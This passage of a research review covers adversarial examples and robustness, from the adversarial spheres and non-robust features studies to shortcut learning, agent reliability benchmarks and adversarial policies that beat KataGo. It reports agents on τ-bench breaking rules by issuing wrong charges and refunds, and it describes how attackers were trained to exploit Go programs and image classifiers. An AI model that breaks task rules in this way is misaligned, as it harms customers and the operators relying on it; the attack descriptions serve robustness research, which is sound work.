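No known formula describes photographs, so it is hard to tell how much the data and the predictor each contribute to these errors. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, uses a task simple enough to analyse completely. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The predictor has to tell which sphere the point is on. Measuring the point's distance from the centre gives the right answer every time.

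A network with two hidden layers was trained on 50 million random points and then classified 20 million new ones without error. Gilmer and colleagues put its error rate at less than 1 in 10 million. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), a later paper with some of the same authors, gives a figure of less than $10^{-8}$ for this work. The 20 million error-free tests alone support an upper limit of only about 1.5 in 10 million, at 95% confidence.

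The errors were nevertheless easy to find. The attack moved a random starting point along its own sphere, so the correct answer could not change. On the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, although this does not prove that there were none.

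They also trained a simpler network whose errors can be worked out on paper. After a rotation of the input, it calculates

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2$$

and answers "outer" if the total exceeds 1. The $z_i$ are the rotated coordinates and the $\alpha_i$ are weights that come from training. The network makes no errors at all if every weight is between $1/1.3^2$, about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 weights were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$.

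The network can get almost all its answers right even when most of its weights are wrong. On the inner sphere, the squared coordinates add up to 1, and at a random point each is about 1/500. The weighted total is therefore close to the average of the weights, and weights that are too large cancel out those that are too small. Suppose one weight is 1.2. At a random point, that coordinate adds about 0.0024 to the total. But at the point that lies entirely along that coordinate, the total is 1.2, and the network wrongly answers "outer". Random draws almost never land near such points, but an attacker can move towards them by shifting a point along the coordinates whose weights are too large.

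Average and worst-case loss also moved in opposite directions on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network with weights that made no errors and then continued ordinary training. The average loss on test points kept falling, but within 1,000 training steps the attack could find errors again. These errors were too rare to raise the average.

For any predictor on this task, Gilmer and colleagues prove a limit on the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. If the predictor gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, that distance is at most about

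$$\frac{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

In 500 dimensions, this limit on distance is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.25 for an error rate of $10^{-8}$. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and the measured distances were all close to the limit for the observed error rate. The network's design made little difference. On this task, reducing the volume of errors does little to move them away from ordinary inputs, though Goodfellow, who co-wrote both papers, argues that volume is mostly irrelevant to security.

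The limit doesn't apply to a predictor that makes no errors. With an unlimited supply of training points, the simpler network learned weights that were all in the safe range. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that needs only a modest number of points to make almost no errors, natural or adversarial. It works because random points on the inner sphere are almost all about 1.41 apart, while those on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. If a program links every pair of points separated by less than a threshold slightly above 1.41, the inner points join into one cluster and the outer ones stay isolated. The theorem shows that any remaining errors will be close to ordinary points, but nothing about the two spheres forces a predictor to make errors.

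### Do these bounds apply to real images?

Real images need not behave like random points on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digits by constructing a hypothetical error set that contained 1% of the images but was an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network they trained had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. Unlike points on a sphere, digit images vary far more in some directions than in others, so an error set at the far end of a direction with high variation can be far from most images. Therefore, no theorem could show that a 1% error rate by itself requires errors to be as close as the network's.

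Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) made this kind of check systematic in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. A population is concentrated if any set that contains a noticeable share of it is close to almost all of it, as on the spheres. To measure this, they looked for an error set that was close to as few images as possible. They found the regions where images cluster most densely, drew boxes around them and treated everything outside the boxes as an error. Then they enlarged this error set by the size of the allowed change and counted how many images it covered.

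When each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image could change by up to 8/255, a constructed error set that covered 14% of the images grew to cover 29%. A real classifier trained to resist attacks had an ordinary error rate of 12.7% but got 53% wrong under attack. The gap was much smaller for one kind of change to MNIST digits, with 8.3% for the constructed set and 10.7% for the classifier. When the limit was on straight-line distance, the figures were 2% and 20%.

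Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are brittle. A better search might find an error set that does even less damage, which would widen the gap. But their estimate may also overstate how much robustness is achievable in practice, because the boxes show only that a robust error set exists, and nobody has shown how to train a classifier that has it.

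This result is compatible with Ford and colleagues' finding that models were close to the theoretical limit, because the two studies concern different populations. Ford and colleagues studied noisy copies of a single image, which follow a bell curve by construction, so the theorem applies to them exactly. Mahloujifar and colleagues studied natural images, which follow no known formula. Together, the studies suggest that a model's errors in noise explain much of why errors are so close to its inputs, but that nothing in the distribution of natural images forces the model to make as many errors as it does.

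Other theorems hold that adversarial examples are inevitable for every classifier, even a perfect one, if each class of images is spread widely through the space of possible images. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is packed into a small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, estimated the volume that each class takes up at several resolutions, using photographs of seeds, photographs of food and images from AI generators. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. These estimates are rough because the researchers had to generate thousands of altered versions of a few hundred originals to get enough images. With volumes this small, the inevitability theorem that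 they examined guarantees nothing, because its lower bound on the chance of an adversarial example falls below zero.

The classifiers still became easier to attack as the images grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared the most robust of 16 networks at each resolution. When they enlarged the images from 64 to 400 pixels on a side, the average squared change per pixel needed for an attack to succeed 90% of the time fell by a factor of about 6 for the food photographs and more than 20 for the AI-generated images. The larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total length of the change increased. If $\sigma$ and $\mu$ stayed the same, the half-space formula would keep that length constant, and the squared change per pixel would fall 39-fold. The measured trend is in the direction that high-dimensional geometry suggests, but it is weaker than this simple calculation predicts.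 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry together with the data or from the design of the networks.

Human vision is another reason to think that better predictors are possible. Ford and colleagues point out that people are far better than image models at recognising objects in noisy pictures, and a lower error rate on noisy pictures allows the nearest error to be farther away. But the comparison is limited, because nobody can calculate the worst change to a picture for a human viewer the way an attacker can for a network whose parameters are known. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues also note that such changes may fool people who have only limited time to look.

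## Why training for accuracy produces brittle predictors

High-dimensional geometry partly explains brittleness, and training explains much of the rest. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that helps predict the label, even one that a tiny change to the input could reverse.

### Ten thousand weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a task simple enough to work by hand. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. If $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, so the feature is almost worthless on its own.

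Together the weak features are excellent. Their average still has mean $0.03y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side, and the sign of the average is right with probability

$$\Phi(0.03/0.01)=\Phi(3)\approx 99.9\%.$$

If an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, only 6% of each feature's standard deviation, the mean becomes $-0.03y$ and accuracy falls to $\Phi(-3)$, about 0.1%. If the 10,000 shifts had random signs instead, they would mostly cancel, and the average would typically move by about 0.0006, which would hardly affect accuracy.

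A predictor that used only the strong feature would be right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.06 cannot change the sign of a feature that is always 1 or -1. But training for accuracy does not favor it over a predictor that scores 99.9%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, when the weak features are slightly stronger ($\eta$ of at least 0.04 in this example), ordinary training gives a standard kind of linear classifier more than 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs and less than 1% under attack. Training the same classifier on the worst-case loss gives it 95% accuracy on both.

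The padded advertisement got past the spam filter the same way, with seven harmless words instead of 10,000 small shifts. Tsipras and colleagues found something similar in linear classifiers for handwritten digits. An ordinary classifier gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one ignored features whose correlation fell below a certain threshold.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

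Photographs don't come with a list of weak and strong features. To study them, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an animal looks. After scaling the features to a common size, they call one useful if it correlates with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0.$$

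It is robustly useful if the correlation remains positive after the worst allowed change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A non-robust feature, as defined here, helps predict the label but may not do so under attack. In the worked example, each weak feature's correlation with the label is about 0.03 before the attack and −0.03 after it.

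Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether real images contain such features by building a training set that looks mislabeled to a person. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a different class as a target and calculated a small change that made an ordinary classifier give the target label. They stored the altered image with that label, so a picture that plainly shows a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

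In one version, the target label was random, so the visible content was almost useless for predicting it. In the other, the target label followed a fixed rule, so every dog image might be labeled "cat", and the visible content was misleading. A classifier that had learned from the visible dogs would label real dogs "cat" and have close to zero accuracy.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images |
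|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% |
| Altered images, target labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10%. On a subset of ImageNet, models trained on the two altered sets reached 87.9% and 64.4% accuracy. In the fixed-rule version, only the calculated changes linked the label "cat" to real cats, so those changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats and help to classify them.

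In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove such patterns by building images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, so the brittleness of the usual classifiers depends partly on the data and not only on the training method. However, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports that such "robust" datasets still contain non-robust features, which would explain why classifiers trained on them are less robust than adversarially trained ones.

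Shared features also help to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, as they did when Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digits. Networks trained on the same kind of images are likely to learn the same fragile patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set, adversarial examples from the original network more often fooled the designs that had learned more from that set.

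*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends this finding from everyday photographs to medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors to non-robust features. Features that raise average accuracy can apparently mislead a predictor even when nobody has altered the input.

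### Some adversarial examples are bugs after all

One objection to this work, published in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, was that the calculated changes might have carried faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on provably robust features alone. With random target labels, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, so leakage accounts for some of that result. It reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing, with the fixed rule, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy in that version.

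Alternatively, the new classifier might just be copying the old one, whose answers supplied the labels. Responding to Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues point out that the experiment works across different network designs, so the new classifier cannot be copying the old one's parameters. It could be copying the old one's features, but that would be consistent with their original claim.

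Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features by searching for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained the same way from different random starting points, still gave the correct answer. These examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Standard adversarial examples with changes of the same size fooled the fresh network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new examples, the resulting classifier got 2.5% of ordinary test images right, because it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

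The same replication suggests that the original result is less uniform, because how much a classifier relied on the hidden patterns depended on the attack. With standard attacks that limited the change to each pixel, the classifier labeled 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly and gave 40.4% the wrong label that the fixed rule attached to the visible object. With attacks that limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, it labeled 33.2% correctly and gave 27.3% the rule's wrong label. Both classifiers learned something from the hidden patterns.

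Nakkiran also showed that brittleness can arise even when the data have no fragile patterns to learn. Networks were trained to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of the images. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. A large network trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples, including the mislabelled ones, failed on almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping the training early gave a robust network. Overfitting caused the brittleness in this case, but it cannot explain adversarial examples in general.

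*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that bugs exist and says the original paper was never meant to deny it. The original claim was that removing bugs would not be enough, because a bug-free network trained for accuracy would still use fragile features that make it more accurate. The replies do not refute this narrower claim, which is the one premise 2 needs.

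### Shortcuts and the pneumonia classifier

Patterns that people can see can also be unreliable. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them will do well on images of cows in fields but fail on an image of a cow on a beach.

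"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a simple example using pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features separated them perfectly: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A small network learned to use position. It did well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the positions changed. People would have used shape, but nothing in the training data showed that shape was the intended rule.

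In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a shortcut in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana University's network, so a classifier could use the source of an X-ray to help predict pneumonia. A classifier trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

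Knowing the hospital helped a great deal on the first test. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861. The hospital was also easy to identify from X-rays, because a network trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Geirhos and colleagues give a metal token on the scan as one clue to the hospital. When Zech and colleagues scored the pneumonia classifier separately within each hospital, where identifying the hospital could not help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

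This is strong circumstantial evidence, but the hospitals differed in many ways besides their pneumonia rates. Zech and colleagues therefore built groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the classifier did about as well at Indiana as on test patients from the two hospitals. When one had a rate of 9% and the other 1%, it scored higher on test patients from those two hospitals but no better at Indiana.

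The shortcut seems to have inflated the test score more than it damaged the classifier. At Indiana, the classifiers trained on data from one hospital had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756, lower than the combined classifier's 0.815, though these figures are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. A hospital that bought the combined classifier might have got the best one available but greatly overestimated how well it worked.

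The case is also evidence against the idea that more data will remove shortcuts. Adding a second hospital's data created this shortcut, because a network could use a hospital's identity to predict pneumonia only if it was trained on data from both. Geirhos and colleagues note that large datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

### Equal scores, different rules

If three rules fit the training images of stars and moons and score equally on the test, a developer cannot tell from the score which one the network has learned. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce predictors that have equal test scores but behave differently in stress tests, which use deliberately changed inputs.

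Suppose most spam in a provider's training mail contains a web link and comes from a new address. Training starts from random parameters, so one run might produce a filter that relies mainly on links and another a filter that relies mainly on addresses, both with 98% accuracy. If spammers start using hijacked accounts, which have old addresses, only the filter that relies on addresses fails. The provider could have discovered this beforehand by testing both filters on spam from old addresses, but not by comparing their accuracy scores.

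Nakkiran's experiment shows how much the random start can matter. The target network and the fresh one had the same design and training images, yet attacks tailored to one almost never worked on the other. The two networks therefore make mistakes on different inputs near the same photographs. Shortcuts and underspecification can also occur separately. If every run learns the position of the stars, for example, the training procedure produces a shortcut but gives consistent results.

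### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

If fragile features raise accuracy, giving them up should lower it. For their own task, Tsipras and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$, and the attacker may shift each feature by at least $2\eta$, then any predictor with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has accuracy under attack of at most

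$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$ the limit is $19\delta$, so a predictor that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs can be right on at most 19% under attack, and one that is right on 96% can be right on at most 76%.

In 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong label. To reach 99% accuracy, a predictor must classify at least four in five of these inputs correctly, which means following the weak features against the strong one. The attack takes an input whose strong feature is correct and makes its weak features point to the other label. The result is indistinguishable from an ordinary input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so the predictor gives it the other class's label at least four times in five, however much data it was trained on.

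Even where a robust predictor exists, finding it can take more examples than finding an accurate one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) analyses a case where two classes form overlapping bell-shaped clouds in $d$ dimensions and one example is enough to learn a predictor with good ordinary accuracy. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give the number needed for robust accuracy as at least proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. The weights learned from a single example are very noisy. On ordinary inputs the effects of that noise largely cancel, but an attacker who can shift every number in the input can make them add up. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise.

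Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real images are not like the task in the theorem, where the classes overlap. They measured the distance between images with different labels, taking the largest difference in any one pixel value, and compared it with the changes that attackers may make in standard experiments:

| Images | Usual limit on the change | Smallest distance between differently labelled training images |
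|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Subset of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In every row, the smallest distance between images from different classes is more than twice the limit on how far an attacker can move an image. The last two rows exclude a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. Suppose every pair of images from different classes is at least $2r$ apart, and an attacker can move an image by less than $r$. The altered image is then less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from any other, so a predictor that picks the nearest class is always right, with or without the attack.

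This proves that such a predictor exists if the whole population is as well separated as the samples, but building it would require knowing every image that belongs to each class. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained were far from this ideal. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on unaltered test images and 0% under attack, while the most robust method in their main comparison gave 84.5% and 48.6%. A network given standard adversarial training resisted attack on about 93% of the training images but only 43.5% of the test images. Yang and colleagues take this gap as a sign that current methods generalise poorly, and it also fits the theory that robustness needs more data. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap and often improved test accuracy both with and without attack, but it did not remove the trade-off between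 accuracy and robustness.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Tsipras and colleagues allow that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a given set of images, but that networks may still rely on fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task on which a perfect and robust predictor exists but ordinary training produces an accurate, brittle one. So premise 2 does not depend on an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. The dispute matters more for how developers will respond to brittleness. Yang and colleagues point out that most inputs to a deployed system are ordinary, so a designer who must give up accuracy to gain robustness may well decide not to.

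### Features that share the same directions

Researchers have recently looked for a cause inside the network. Each layer represents an input as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Features correspond to directions in that space. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which requires some of the directions to overlap. This is called superposition. It usually does little harm, because few features are active at once.

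An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. Suppose each of 100 unrelated features overlaps with the "airliner" direction by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. Changing one feature by 0.1 moves the airliner score by 0.01. Changing all 100 by 0.1, each in the direction that raises the score, moves it by 1. Small effects add up as they did with the 10,000 weak features, but these features need not have anything to do with airliners. This would explain why the changes look like static to a person.

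Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues more narrowly that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. It also proposes that attacks transfer between networks because correlations in the data constrain how a network arranges its features, so networks trained on similar data tend to have similar overlaps.

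The evidence that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks is suggestive so far. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. It also reports a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and an estimate of the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training lowers this estimate. But *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes networks drop non-robust features because attacks on them are damaging and because they interfere more with other features. A network with fewer features has less need to overlap them, so superposition and vulnerability could fall together even if the non-robust features caused much of the vulnerability.

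*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead attributes adversarial examples to the high dimensionality of the set of all inputs that a network assigns to each concept. It argues that removing adversarial examples might require lowering that dimensionality. It also argues that the older idea that networks fail only on inputs unlike any natural image is not a complete explanation, because researchers have found adversarial examples among realistic images too.

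## Whether more capable models are less brittle

Many of the classifiers in these experiments are small or old, so a critic could accept all the results and still expect brittleness to fade as models improve. Premise 2 would then be true only temporarily. The critic might claim that robustness rises with capability, or even that it rises as fast. Neither claim is enough for someone deploying a model, who needs it to be robust enough for their particular use.

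Suppose a model gets 10% of ordinary inputs wrong and 20% of slightly altered ones, and its successor gets 1% and 5% wrong. The successor is more robust, but its robustness has lagged behind its accuracy, since altering an input used to double the error rate and now multiplies it by five. A 5% error rate may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for approving payments.

### Changes that nobody chose

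The evidence that more capable models are less brittle is strongest for ordinary changes in conditions. The ranking of classifiers hardly changed when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found strong correlations between accuracy before and after several other shifts, including shifts in satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlations held across network designs and amounts of training data. For shifts like these, picking the model with the best ordinary test score is a good way to pick the most robust one.

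All the models can perform poorly under the new conditions even when the correlation is strong. The best ImageNet classifier still lost more than ten points of accuracy. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions and for tissue slides from a different hospital, so a developer has to check whether the correlation holds for the shift they expect.

There is now similar evidence about agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web research and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which they help airline customers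 and can change bookings or issue refunds.

The researchers ran every task five times under normal conditions and then changed the conditions in three ways. They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the names and formats in the data that the tools return, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. For each kind of change, they define robustness as

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under changed conditions}}{\text{baseline accuracy}},\,1\right).$$

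Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to tool failures and format changes. Rewording caused more problems, though its effect varied substantially between models, and the newest models were generally only modestly better. An agent that recovers from a failed database call may still go wrong when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Still, robustness generally improved with model size, which supports the critic's most modest claim.

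Because the measure is a ratio, it doesn't reflect how accurate an agent is. An agent that falls from 40% to 36% accuracy scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 80% to 72%, although the second is right twice as often in both conditions. When accuracy is close to 100%, the ratio can also make a serious problem look small. An agent that falls from 99% to 97% scores 0.98, but its error rate triples.

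Robustness accounts for three of the study's twelve metrics. The others cover consistency, predictability and safety:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four metrics) | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, actions and cost | Outcomes varied between runs for all models; smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so |
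| Robustness (three) | Accuracy after tool failures, format changes and rewording, relative to the baseline | Mostly near the maximum, except for rewording |
| Predictability (three) | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | The match improved noticeably; the separation generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety (two) | How often agents break rules, and how severe the breaches are | Recent models broke far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach |

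Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, predictability and robustness into one reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. They conclude that capability gains have brought only small gains in reliability. They exclude safety from the score because an average could hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

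Part of this lag may come from how the study measures consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that always or never solves the task scores 1, while one that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. A model that goes from never to usually solving a task becomes less consistent by this measure, even though most users would prefer the later version. An agent that succeeded in every run under every condition would have perfect outcome consistency and robustness, so the gap could close if accuracy got high enough. But people are already using agents, and someone who relies on one that succeeds three times in five has good reason to care that they can't tell which runs will fail.

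The study uses two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to tools for each. It tests only natural variation and incidental faults, not attacks, so its results are relevant to accidents but don't show how the same agents would perform against someone trying to make them fail.

### A superhuman program that loses to a weak player

The board game Go is a good test of whether a predictor can be so capable that attacks no longer work. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Each tries to control more of the board than the other, and can capture stones by surrounding them. The best programs are far stronger than any human, and they learn by playing against themselves, so they face an opponent trying to beat them in every training game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly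 available program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

KataGo chooses each move by combining a neural network's predictions with a search through possible continuations. Players measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It trained against increasingly strong versions of KataGo, because an attacker that lost every game would have little to learn from.

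The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by creating positions in which KataGo passed too early. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game while it was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

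The researchers repeated the training against the patched version of KataGo and got a very different attack. The new attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, while the attacker surrounds the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the whole ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

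This attacker plays Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Ordinary measures of playing strength would not reveal a weakness like this because they are based on the assumption that a player who beats a champion is at least champion-level.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games. He then played a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help and won more than 90% of the games. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before their directed search found it.

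More search made KataGo harder to beat, but only gradually. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo had a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it had ten million. With ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour on high-end home hardware. Increasing the search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 visits to ten million, reduced the attacker's win rate by about 25 percentage points.

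### Defending the Go program

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated KataGo, the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence, with over twice as much of the special training, and two other defences. In one, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and this might be why it judges large rings badly.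 Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it to roughly the level of the top human players.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 version) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
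| Training on attack positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series, ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker, ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could then recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network even receives a marker for moves the rule makes illegal.

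The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against the original KataGo. But the last attacker in the series, trained with about a quarter of the defender's total training computation, still won 42% of games when KataGo had sixteen times as many visits.

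Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, but defending against a new one is much harder. Most of the attacks that worked were variants of the ring that differed in its size or in the stones inside it. People find these differences subtle and can defend against all the variants about equally well. KataGo had trained on many rings but apparently had not learned what they have in common. Training against a wider variety of attacks might teach it this, but finding them takes a lot of computation. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

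The same attack worked against the vision transformer, so Tseng and colleagues doubt that convolutional networks are the cause. They suspect training by self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet a strategy that it would not use. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, instead trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. On 24 games from the original ring attacker, the attack still succeeded 70.44% of the time against the purely convolutional network, so self-play is unlikely to be the whole cause. It succeeded 23.91% of the time against the network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers, so the design of the network also seems to matter. That improvement is large, but it was measured against an existing attacker, and several earlier defences had also worked until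 someone trained a new attacker.

### How far adversarial training has come

The record for image classifiers is longer and easier to measure. Their main defence is adversarial training, which looks for the parameters that minimise the average of the worst loss over the allowed changes, instead of the ordinary average loss. Nobody can calculate the worst loss exactly for a large network, so training approximates it by attacking each image. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, the set of allowed changes, $\Delta$, lets each colour value move by up to 8/255. The procedure starts from a small random change and improves it in steps:

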